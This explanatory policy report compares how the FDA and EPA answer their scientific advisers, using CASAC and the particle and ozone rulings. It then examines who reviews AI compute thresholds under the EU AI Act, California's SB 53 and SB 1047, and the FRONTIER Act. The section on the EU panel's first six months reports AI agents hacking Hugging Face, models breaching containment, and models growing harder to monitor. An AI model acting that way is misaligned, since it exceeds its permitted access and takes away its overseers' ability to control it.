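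The FDA seldom asks its advisers to review new evidence on a drug they have already voted on. It held a second vote on only eight new drugs between 2010 and 2021. Six had lost the first vote, and all six won the second. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, suggests that the agency avoids second meetings before controversial reversals to protect its reputation. The agency may also skip them when it believes that new data have answered the committee's objections. It rarely explains in detail why it approved a drug after a negative vote, so outsiders often cannot tell why it skipped a second meeting.

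## How the EPA must answer its advisers on air quality limits

The FDA can go against a committee's vote without publishing detailed reasons. The Clean Air Act, by contrast, requires the EPA to explain any important difference between a national air pollution limit it sets and what the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) recommended. Opponents of the limit can ask a court to examine the explanation.

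### What the Clean Air Act requires

The EPA sets limits for six common pollutants: particles, ozone, lead, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. Primary limits must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and secondary limits must protect public welfare, which includes crops, wildlife, buildings and visibility. Congress created the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) in 1977, when the limits were fairly new and already controversial. In *State of Mississippi v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to the limits, quoted a House committee's wish for "continued independent scientific review" of the EPA's judgment.

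Section 109 of the Act, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *National primary and secondary ambient air quality standards* (2011), sets the timetable. Every five years, the EPA must thoroughly review the science and the limits and make any appropriate revisions. CASAC must do its own review on the same cycle and recommend changes. CASAC's first deadline was January 1, 1980, and the EPA's was December 31 of that year, which gave the agency a year to act on the advice. The EPA Administrator chooses all seven CASAC members, including those in the three reserved seats.

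Congress also asked CASAC to report any harmful economic or social effects of the strategies for meeting the limits. However, the Supreme Court ruled in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets the limits. The economic advice is still useful to the states, which decide how to clean up their air.

The duty to explain applies when the EPA proposes a limit and again when it issues the final rule. If the EPA disputes CASAC's science, it must give a scientific reason, and judges check whether the evidence supports that reason. The EPA can also accept the science but choose a different limit on policy grounds, for instance if it considers the remaining health effects too mild to count as harmful. Judges give the agency more latitude on policy decisions.

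### One revision from start to finish

The EPA's latest change to the annual limit for fine particles took almost three years, from June 2021 to early 2024. Fine particles are specks up to 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs, and most come from burning fuel.

EPA scientists begin by writing an Integrated Science Assessment, which reviews the research on a pollutant and grades the evidence that it causes each suspected effect. The agency had published one on particles in 2019, so this time it wrote a supplement on the newer studies. Staff then prepare a policy assessment, which sets out the limits the evidence could support and estimates the health risks that would remain under them.

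CASAC reviews drafts of both documents in public, usually with the help of a larger panel of specialists. A limit specifies the permitted concentration, what to measure, the period over which to average the measurements, and how to decide whether an area complies, and CASAC advises on all four. The daily limit for fine particles, for example, allows roughly six days a year above the stated concentration.

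In March 2022, CASAC advised lowering the annual limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter, with most members favoring 8 to 10. The EPA proposed a limit of 9 to 10 in January 2023 and asked for comments on anything from 8 to 11. After answering the significant comments, it chose 9. The final rule, EPA's *Reconsideration of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2024), left the daily limit unchanged.

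The choice of 9 micrograms depended on studies that compare death and illness among people exposed to different amounts of pollution. The lowest average concentration in the key US studies that found harm was 9.3 micrograms, and the Administrator set the limit slightly below it. Scientists have found no safe level of fine particles or ozone, so air that meets the limit may still cause harm, and somebody has to decide how much of that risk is acceptable.

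Industry groups and 24 states led by Kentucky and West Virginia then challenged the rule. The court ruled in June 2026, five years after the EPA announced the reconsideration.

### The particle limit that a court sent back

In 2006 the EPA lowered the daily limit for fine particles from 65 to 35 micrograms but kept the annual limit at 15. CASAC had recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14.

The EPA argued that studies of long-term exposure should determine the annual limit and that the daily limit would address harm from short-term exposure. CASAC and EPA staff pointed to three short-term studies, from Canada, California and Phoenix, that found harm in places where the annual average was below 15 micrograms. CASAC also noted that some cities had fairly high pollution all year but rarely exceeded 35 micrograms in a day. A stricter daily limit would change little in those cities, and only a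 lower annual limit would help.

In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2009), a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit found the EPA's answer to CASAC inadequate. The agency had not disputed CASAC's account of the short-term studies and had said only that it was "more appropriate" to use them for the daily limit. In 1997 it had treated such studies as relevant to the annual limit, and it did not adequately explain the change. The judges also thought the EPA had dismissed evidence of lung damage in children too quickly.

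The court sent the annual limit back to the EPA for a better explanation or a new decision, but did not order it to adopt 13 or 14. It left 15 in force meanwhile, because striking down even a weak limit would have removed some protection. Although the challengers won, the EPA did not lower the limit to 12 until December 2012, more than six years after it had rejected CASAC's advice.

CASAC had also written to the EPA in September 2006, shortly after the Administrator signed the rule. The judges refused to consider that letter because it was not in the record on which he had based his decision. Advisers who want a court to consider their objections have to raise them before the agency decides.

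### Ozone and the cost of vague advice

The EPA departed from CASAC's advice again in 2008, this time on ozone. A CASAC panel of 23 scientists unanimously recommended lowering the limit from 0.08 parts per million to between 0.060 and 0.070. The EPA chose 0.075 and won in court.

The agency agreed that ozone was harmful at 0.08 parts per million, because experiments had shown reduced lung function in healthy volunteers who breathed it at that concentration. It argued that the evidence became steadily less certain below 0.075. Few people had taken part in experiments at much lower concentrations, and studies of whole populations could not easily separate the effects of ozone from those of other pollutants. A stricter limit would require assumptions about harm at low levels that the Administrator was "not prepared to make."

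This argument would have failed if CASAC had concluded, as a matter of science, that ozone was likely to cause harm at 0.070. The EPA would then have had to explain why the evidence did not justify the committee's confidence, and a general reference to uncertainty would not have been enough. But the judges could not tell whether CASAC had concluded this. The committee had written of "overwhelming scientific evidence" for a limit no higher than 0.070, but had also acknowledged scientific uncertainty about which lower level would fully protect health. Its recommendation might therefore have reflected the members' views on how cautious to be, which the law leaves to the EPA to decide.

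The ruling is logical but hard on the advisers, who wrote their letters years before the judges asked for scientific judgments to be separated from policy advice. It also lets an agency benefit somewhat when its advisers are imprecise. CASAC learned from the ruling, and in 2014 it advised that the science supported an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070, then separately gave its policy advice to go below 0.070 for a better margin of safety. The EPA chose 0.070 in 2015. The D.C. Circuit (2019) upheld that limit, which was within CASAC's scientific range.

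The EPA did worse in court on its secondary limits. In the 2008 ozone review, CASAC and EPA staff agreed that a limit meant to protect plants should add up exposure over a growing season instead of averaging it over eight hours. CASAC recommended a seasonal total of 7 to 15 units. The EPA instead made the secondary limit identical to the primary one. It defended this by comparing that limit with a seasonal total of 21, the weakest option its staff had proposed, but never explained why 21 would be enough. The court sent the decision back in 2013, as it had in 2009 when the EPA compared its visibility limit with one of the least protective options available. The EPA again made the two ozone limits identical in 2015, and the court again sent the secondary limit back in 2019.

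### Missed deadlines and a disbanded panel

The duty to explain has no effect if the EPA never reaches a decision. The agency completed its particle reviews in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020, missing the Act's five-year deadline each time. The next ozone review after 1997 took until 2008. The Act sets no automatic penalty for lateness, and the old limit stays in force while the EPA delays, but outside groups can sue to force a decision. Environmental groups did so in 2003 over the late particle review, and the agency agreed to a court-supervised timetable.

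The first Trump administration gave slow reviews as one reason for changing the process. In 2018 Administrator Scott Pruitt announced a "back to basics" policy meant to finish reviews on time. Health and environmental groups complained in *Petition to EPA for Administrative Reconsideration of Final PM NAAQS* (2021) that the policy had cut short the scientific review and filled review boards with industry appointees.

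That October Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, disbanded the panel of about 20 specialists who were helping CASAC review the particle limits. He also dropped plans for a similar panel on ozone. The Act requires only the seven-member committee, so the EPA could argue that it was following the law. But seven people cannot cover every field a particle review involves, including statistics, heart disease and atmospheric chemistry. In April 2019 CASAC told the EPA that it needed more expertise, and asked the agency to bring back the panel or appoint a similar one. The EPA instead hired a group of consultants who answered members' questions in writing.

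In October 2019, 20 of the former panelists met on their own near Washington, with support from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University, chaired the meeting. The group called itself the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel and unanimously recommended an annual limit of 8 to 10 micrograms. The EPA could treat the report as an ordinary public comment. It had to respond to significant comments, but the special duty to explain did not apply, because that duty covers CASAC's recommendations, not those of a panel the agency has dissolved.

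The official committee could not agree whether to keep the limit at 12 micrograms. Members who wanted to keep it stressed the uncertainty of the evidence. Others pointed to studies that found harm even after excluding people exposed to more than 12 micrograms. In December 2020 the EPA sided with the first group and kept the limit. The split made it easier for the agency to meet its duty to explain, since it could adopt the reasons of the members it agreed with.

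### How much the change of members mattered

The Biden administration replaced most of the committee in 2021 and reconvened a specialist panel on particles. The new CASAC chair, the biostatistician Lianne Sheppard, had belonged to the independent panel. A majority of the new committee recommended a range of 8 to 10, the same range the independent panel had recommended.

The newer studies seem to have had some effect on the committee's advice, beyond any effort by each administration to pick members who would give it the answer it wanted. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026), two members served in both reviews, and one of them, who had earlier supported keeping the limit at 12, decided after the newer studies that it was inadequate. One person's change of mind cannot show how the whole of the earlier committee would have responded to those studies.

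The two Administrators also used the evidence differently. The 2020 Administrator averaged the mean concentrations reported in a set of US studies, got 13.5 micrograms, and considered a limit of 12 adequate because it was below that average. The 2024 Administrator looked at the study with the lowest mean, 9.3, and gave weight to studies that combined air monitors with computer models of pollution. The 2024 approach is more cautious because it aims to protect people at the concentrations found in the cleanest places studied. No experiment can establish which approach is right. A committee's advice on this question therefore depends partly on how much risk its members will tolerate, so changing the members can change the recommended range even if the old and new members both read the studies competently.

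### The attempt to undo the 2024 limit

The second Trump administration decided early that it did not want the limit of 9. In March 2025 the EPA announced a "path forward" to help manufacturers and small businesses, according to EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) for PM*. The court had heard the challenge to the limit in December 2024 but had not yet ruled. The EPA asked the court to wait and twice said it intended to write a replacement rule.

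In November 2025 the EPA asked the court to strike down the limit. It now agreed with the industry groups that the 2024 rule was unlawful because the agency had ignored costs and had not carried out a thorough review first. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, points out that this would have let the agency avoid proposing a rule and answering comments, as it usually must. Nor would the EPA have had to explain a departure from CASAC's advice, because that duty applies to rules and not to requests made in court. The EPA had no CASAC at the time, having dismissed every member in January.

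On June 26, 2026, a three-judge panel unanimously refused the request and upheld the limit. Douglas Ginsburg, a Reagan appointee who had also sat on the 2009 panel, wrote the opinion. The judges held that the Act requires a thorough review every five years but allows the EPA to revise a limit sooner based on the most relevant new research. Otherwise the agency could not respond promptly when the science changed. They rejected the cost argument because the Supreme Court had settled that question in 2001.

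CASAC's advice helped the EPA's original decision survive. The judges cited the committee's unanimous view that 12 was inadequate as one of the Administrator's good reasons for changing policy. States had accused the Administrator of pursuing environmental justice and climate goals instead of public health, but the judges observed that the states had not accused CASAC of improper motives. Industry groups argued that the EPA's own evidence supported a limit of 10 instead of 9. The judges replied that the Administrator had given a permissible reason for choosing 9, to protect people living where pollution is highest, and that his choice did not have to be the only reasonable one.

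The EPA still had to put the limit into effect. States don't have to write plans to reduce pollution until the agency identifies their areas that violate the limit, and it had missed the deadline for doing so. In July a federal court in California ordered the EPA to name the areas by February 6, 2027, according to *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. In August, Kentucky and the West Virginia Attorney General (2026), joined by other states, asked the Supreme Court to review the June ruling.

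### Whether CASAC's advice decides the case

In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), an environmental lawyer calls consistency with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition" for surviving judicial review. The table compares that claim with six decisions on primary limits. Particle limits are annual averages in micrograms per cubic meter, and ozone limits are in parts per million.

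| Decision | Previous limit | CASAC's advice | EPA's choice | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, 2006 | 15 | 13–14 | 15 | Sent back, 2009 |
| Ozone, 2008 | 0.08 | 0.060–0.070 | 0.075 | Upheld, 2013 |
| Particles, 2012 | 15 | 11–13 | 12 | Upheld, 2014 |
| Ozone, 2015 | 0.075 | 0.060–0.070, preferably below 0.070 | 0.070 | Upheld, 2019 |
| Particles, 2020 | 12 | Divided | 12 | No ruling |
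| Particles, 2024 | 12 | Majority 8–10, minority 10–11 | 9 | Upheld, 2026 |

The EPA does not strictly have to follow CASAC's advice. It set the 2008 ozone limit above the recommended range and won in court, though it was lucky that the advice was ambiguous. It lost on the other four departures from CASAC's advice described here, which concerned the 2006 particle limit and the three secondary limits.

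The claim that following CASAC is enough for a limit to survive in court has a better record. All three primary limits within a range that CASAC recommended survived. In 2009 the court also let the EPA abolish its annual limit for coarser particles, which CASAC had supported. But these are few cases, and a limit within the recommended range may survive because the evidence for it is good. ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, noted after the 2009 ruling that the court had given great weight to recommendations from the EPA's staff as well as CASAC's. When the two agree, as they did in that case, their influences are hard to separate.

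If CASAC's advice matters this much in court, an Administrator has a strong incentive to choose who gives it. The duty to explain strengthens that incentive, because an EPA Administrator who ignores the committee's advice risks losing a lawsuit, while an FDA commissioner can ignore a committee with little legal risk. The Foley Hoag lawyer suggests that this may be why membership has become "something of a political football". He also thinks that repeated overhauls could lead judges to question the committee's objectivity and give its advice less weight. That did not happen in the June 2026 ruling, where the judges noted that most of CASAC's members had changed between the two reviews but still relied on its advice.

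A sympathetic committee would not guarantee success. Whoever advises it, the EPA has to explain why it has abandoned its earlier findings, and the record includes the staff's assessments and comments from outside scientists. The 2020 decision would have been a useful test, because the EPA kept the old limit with the support of only part of a committee it had reshaped. States and environmental groups challenged the decision, but the court has kept the case on hold for more than five years.

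The committee that the EPA appointed in March 2026, again chaired by Louis Anthony Cox, may provide a new test. The latest five-year review of the particle limits was due in December 2025, before the new members arrived. The June ruling also lets the EPA revise a limit between reviews without repeating the full scientific assessment. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer at the firm Bracewell, said this affects what the current EPA can do, since it had wanted to reconsider the rule (Bracewell 2026). The agency could therefore try to raise the limit of 9 using the same flexibility that preserved it. If the new CASAC recommended a higher limit, the EPA would no longer have to explain a disagreement with its advisers, but it would still have to explain why studies that had found harm at an average of 9.3 micrograms no longer justified a limit of 9.

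## Who now advises on AI thresholds

The European Union, California and the US federal government all lack a committee whose main job is to keep an AI coverage threshold up to date. The EU comes closest with its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on general-purpose AI, including which models pose systemic risk. California gave the task to a state department after its governor vetoed a bill that would have involved an expert board. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give the task to an official in the Department of Commerce.

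| Law or bill | Who reviews the threshold | Who can change it | Role of outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, unless the EU's Parliament or Council objects | The Scientific Panel advises on classifying models |
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, every year | The Legislature | None required |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency, every year | The agency, with a board's approval | Most seats on the nine-member board |
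| FRONTIER Act (bill) | An under secretary of commerce, every two years | The under secretary, but only upward | None required |

### Choosing the EU's panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appoints the Scientific Panel to support its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms and do not represent an employer or a country.

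The European Commission accepted applications for its scientific panel from June 16 to September 14, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*. It announced the members' appointment more than eight months later, on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required candidates to have a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. One area was "compute measurements and thresholds", which includes ways to measure training compute and to verify companies' claims about it. The panel should therefore have some members who can advise on the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations.

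The Commission must also appoint between one and three people from each EU country, and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, if suitable candidates apply and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these countries. The Commission lists members from all 27 EU countries, Norway and Iceland, plus 11 from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. Those 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work at universities, and the others come from public bodies, independent research organizations or civil society.

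The panel votes on whom to recommend as chair and vice-chair, and the Commission makes the appointments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of advanced AI, is the chair. The Commission can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality, or who can no longer contribute effectively. Neither the regulation nor the call gives it a general power to dismiss members without a reason. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants to fill vacancies.

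Companies have no seats on the panel. Industry and civil society can advise the Commission through a separate Advisory Forum, which has one co-chair each for commercial and non-commercial views.

### What members must declare

Members may not work for, or have a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their term. The call set the same rule for applicants. The rule does not exclude former employees such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. The regulation describes the banned relationships as ones that "could affect" a member's independence, so the Commission may be able to overlook a trivial contract.

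The ban does not mention shares or research funding, which members have to declare. The declaration form covers the previous five years for most kinds of tie:

- jobs, consulting, unpaid posts and legal work for an organization with an interest in the panel's field
- a part in such an organization's internal decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory board
- research support, whether it went to the member or to the institution where the member works
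- expert opinions or testimony given for an organization in a regulatory, legislative or court case, and posts in which the member represented an interest or defended an opinion

Members also declare current investments of more than €10,000 in a company with an interest in the field, or any stake that carries at least 5% of the votes. They must list patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work could affect, and any relevant interests that they know a spouse, child or parent has. Members must include ties to nonprofit organizations as well as companies, so one who worked for an AI safety group would have to mention it. The form requires names, dates and descriptions but has no column for sums of money, so a reader might learn that a company funded a member's laboratory but not how much it gave.

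Commission staff decide whether a declared interest creates a conflict, and can then reject the candidate or keep the member out of particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The AI Office also checks public information about candidates, such as their publications, whereas FDA staff rely on what members disclose. Unlike the FDA, the Commission publishes each panel member's declarations for as long as they serve, although it takes technical steps to keep the declarations out of search results.

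### Getting information from companies

The panel must go through the AI Office to demand documents from a company. Only a rapporteur, a member the Commission has appointed to lead a particular task, can make the request, and at least a third of the panel must support it (20 people on a panel of 60). The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

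The AI Office must process a complete request within two weeks of receiving it. It considers whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the office agrees to the request, the Commission can require the company to supply the information. The office must give the panel its reasons if it refuses. It also reports regularly on these requests to the AI Board, a body of member state representatives.

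Only the rapporteur and the members appointed to help with the task, normally two, may see what the company sends, and only for a limited time. The rest of the panel must rely on their account. Members can start work on their own initiative, but they apparently cannot request company data until the Commission appoints a rapporteur. They would also do this work unpaid, because the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

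This procedure could give the panel figures that outsiders rarely see. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much compute they used for training and to give the AI Office the record on request. But the figures come from the developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three nonprofit groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about matters such as compute.

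### Qualified alerts

The panel's strongest formal power is to send the AI Office a qualified alert, a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk in the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just those at the meeting, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The regulation also calls for rules on a "silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline normally count as agreeing. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, it could send one without 31 members actively voting for it.

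The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information before then. It can request documents, evaluate the model or order the developer to reduce the risk, and in serious cases the Commission can restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. If the AI Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board and appoints three panel members to advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

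The regulation does not require the AI Office to give the panel reasons for closing an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. The regulation also does not specify whether the Office must publish alerts. It does require publication of the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

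### The panel's influence on the 10^25 threshold

The panel has more formal influence over how individual models are treated than over the threshold itself. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. In both cases the Commission has to judge a particular model, and the panel's duties include advising on such classifications.

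Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

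Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states, but it does not have to consult the Scientific Panel. The panel could still write an opinion on the threshold, either at the AI Office's request or on its own initiative. Publishing that opinion would put some pressure on the Commission, but the Commission would not have to explain why it chose a different number from the one the panel recommended. The EPA does have to explain such disagreements with its clean air advisers.

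### The panel's first six months

On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about incidents in which developers lost control of AI models. Members also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI systems improving themselves. OpenAI agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in one of that year's incidents, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes.

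The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Because the AI Office was already writing to the companies, the panel could help without needing 20 members to support a request of its own.

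Ó hÉigeartaigh told national representatives about the panel's role on November 18, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later the panel met in person for the first time. Members discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and related social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control, and could suggest other topics. The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention the 10^25 threshold or any qualified alert. The work on evaluations could become relevant to thresholds, since better capability tests would give the Commission evidence beyond compute.

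### California's yearly recommendations

SB 53 makes California's Department of Technology responsible for reviewing the law's compute and revenue thresholds, which are in its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update these definitions.

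The department has to consider similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. It also has to take account of input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. The remaining factors are practical ones:

- whether developers can tell before they train or deploy a model that the law will cover them
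- how simple it is to work out whether the law covers a model or developer
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer

Training compute does better on the first two points than on the third.

The section does not require a standing expert panel. The department can consult experts, but the section has no rules on how to choose them, which interests they must disclose or whether they should vote. It also does not give the department power to demand information from developers.

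The California Department of Technology set up a web form to collect outside views and planned information sessions on how to use it. Anyone could comment as an individual or for an organization, but the department would review only what it received before June 1, 2026. It warned that it might publish responses under people's names and told them not to submit confidential or proprietary information, so a company that treats its training compute as a trade secret could not have used the form to disclose it.

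The comments also don't cover developments after the early deadline, such as Anthropic's proposal in June for a threshold of 10^25. The department can still consider that proposal because the law requires it to assess recent evidence itself.

The wording of the task may favor a lower compute threshold. SB 53 says the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier" of AI development, and does not ask the department to find the point at which models become dangerous. Sam McCandlish has disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier-advancing models took fewer than 10^26 operations, so the department would have reason to ask why the definition excludes them even if nobody had shown them to be dangerous.

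The department sends its report to the Legislature, which would have to pass a bill to change a definition. Section 22757.14 does not require lawmakers to vote on the recommendations or explain why they ignored them. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature, showed no report filed by August 7, 2026.

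### The board that SB 1047 would have created

The California Legislature's earlier bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would have given outside experts much more power. It proposed a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds by regulation every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but no update could have taken effect without the board's approval.

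The governor would have appointed five members, subject to confirmation by the state Senate. One would have come from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. The other three would have been experts in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics with expertise in AI, and the Senate Rules Committee two members of any background. The governor therefore could not have chosen the whole board, but each appointing authority could have removed its own appointees at will.

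Members would have been barred from having a financial interest in any entity the board regulated and from taking instructions from anyone. The rule on financial interests would have excluded most employees of the largest AI developers from the industry seat, but someone from a company below the thresholds might have qualified.

The bill set starting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning one that the law already covered. It also set minimum costs of $100 million and $10 million, respectively, to exclude cheap models. The agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the minimum costs, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. If the agency and the board had not agreed on new thresholds by 2027, the original ones would have stayed in force.

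The agency would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, along with comparable federal thresholds and comments from interested groups. Its threshold was meant to cover models that posed a significant risk of such harm, which is a different test from whether a model is at the frontier.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the 10^26 threshold but left out the board. SB 1047 would have made the board independent of the Department of Technology, which now does the reviews alone.

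### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23, 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, as California does. Its revenue and spending tests cover the previous 36 months. A "large frontier developer" has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Because of the spending requirement, the bill can set a much lower revenue threshold than California's and cover well-funded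 laboratories with relatively low sales without also covering small businesses.

Section 3(f) would let a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, raise any of these thresholds by regulation. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to review the thresholds, decide whether an increase was warranted, and publish the decision and reasons. Any increase would have to go through the usual federal notice-and-comment process and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule was published.

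The under secretary could not lower a threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the bill's instructions to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The factors to consider include advances in algorithms and hardware, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on the companies concerned. Higher incomes and cheaper computing could justify raising a threshold. But if better algorithms made models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the under secretary would have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold from 10^26.

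The bill provides for expert panels to advise on granting and revoking auditors' licenses, but not to advise on thresholds. It would require very large developers to have these licensed private auditors, called independent verification organizations, assess how the developers manage catastrophic risk. The under secretary would write procedures for forming panels on particular risks, and the bill leaves the panels' size, membership and voting to those procedures. Section 3(f) does not give the under secretary a specific power to demand companies' training figures for the threshold review.

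On September 9, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action since its introduction (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House had also referred it to the Science Committee. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

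### Classified benchmarks

The federal government already has another way to identify advanced models without relying on compute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give federal agencies access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before a wider release. A model is covered if it meets classified thresholds for cybersecurity capability, according to Hecht, Barron and Teo (2026) in *AI*. The government develops secret benchmarks to decide which models qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize any licensing requirement.

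The order's definition covers only one type of danger, so it could leave out a model that was very good at helping to design biological weapons but poor at hacking. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass or fail, but it also prevents scientists without security clearance from checking whether the benchmarks measure the right abilities or the cutoff makes sense. Hecht and colleagues do not mention any outside committee that would review the benchmarks or the cutoff.

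They point out that the order may interact with state laws that rely on compute. California's Department of Technology has to consider federal guidance on thresholds, but it could hardly recommend a definition like this one, because a developer could not use it to work out before training whether the law would apply, and nobody outside the government could verify the answer.

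## Which committee rules would suit an AI threshold panel

An expert panel on AI thresholds could adopt some FDA and EPA rules almost unchanged, including the FDA's simultaneous voting. It would need faster reviews than the EPA's, stricter limits on company ties than the FDA's, and better access to data than either agency gives its committees.

| Committee rule or practice | Would it suit an AI panel? | Main change or condition |
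|---|---|---|
| Fixed review cycle with a recommended range | Yes, with changes | A review every year instead of every five |
| Duty to explain departures from advice | Yes | Works only where an agency sets the threshold |
| Staggered terms, with removal only for cause | Yes, with changes | Several appointing authorities, in case courts reject limits on removal |
| Waivers for members with company ties | No | Exclude employees and shareholders, but hear them as witnesses |
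| Relying on the agency to check raw data | No | Let the agency demand the data and the panel see it |
| Simultaneous votes with written reasons | Yes | Members vote for a number |
| Agency decides when to consult | No | Let the panel start a review itself |

### What the panel would be judging

A coverage threshold only decides which developers have legal duties. A panel advising on one would have to weigh the time and money developers would spend if harmless models were covered against the information the government would lack if a dangerous model were missed. Asking the panel whether models below 10^26 operations are safe would therefore produce the wrong kind of advice.

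The threshold can therefore be fairly rough. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using compute to select models for closer study. Tests and risk assessments would then help determine what safeguards a developer needs. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, commenting on the draft California report for LawAI, a legal research institute, compare choosing an exact number to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour instead of 66. They also suggest ways to correct mistakes, such as exempting a model that has been in use for months without adding to a particular risk.

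The lack of any settled measure linking compute to harm is harder to get around. CASAC could compare death rates at different concentrations of fine particles, but there is no similar data on the harm done by models of different sizes. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a commentary for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado sees no strong technical basis for 10^26. President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the number before any model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025.

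A panel could avoid part of this problem by checking whether a new model matches the abilities of models that the law already covers. LawAI sees a parallel in how the FDA handles generic drugs, whose makers can get a less rigorous review by showing that their product is similar enough to an approved drug.

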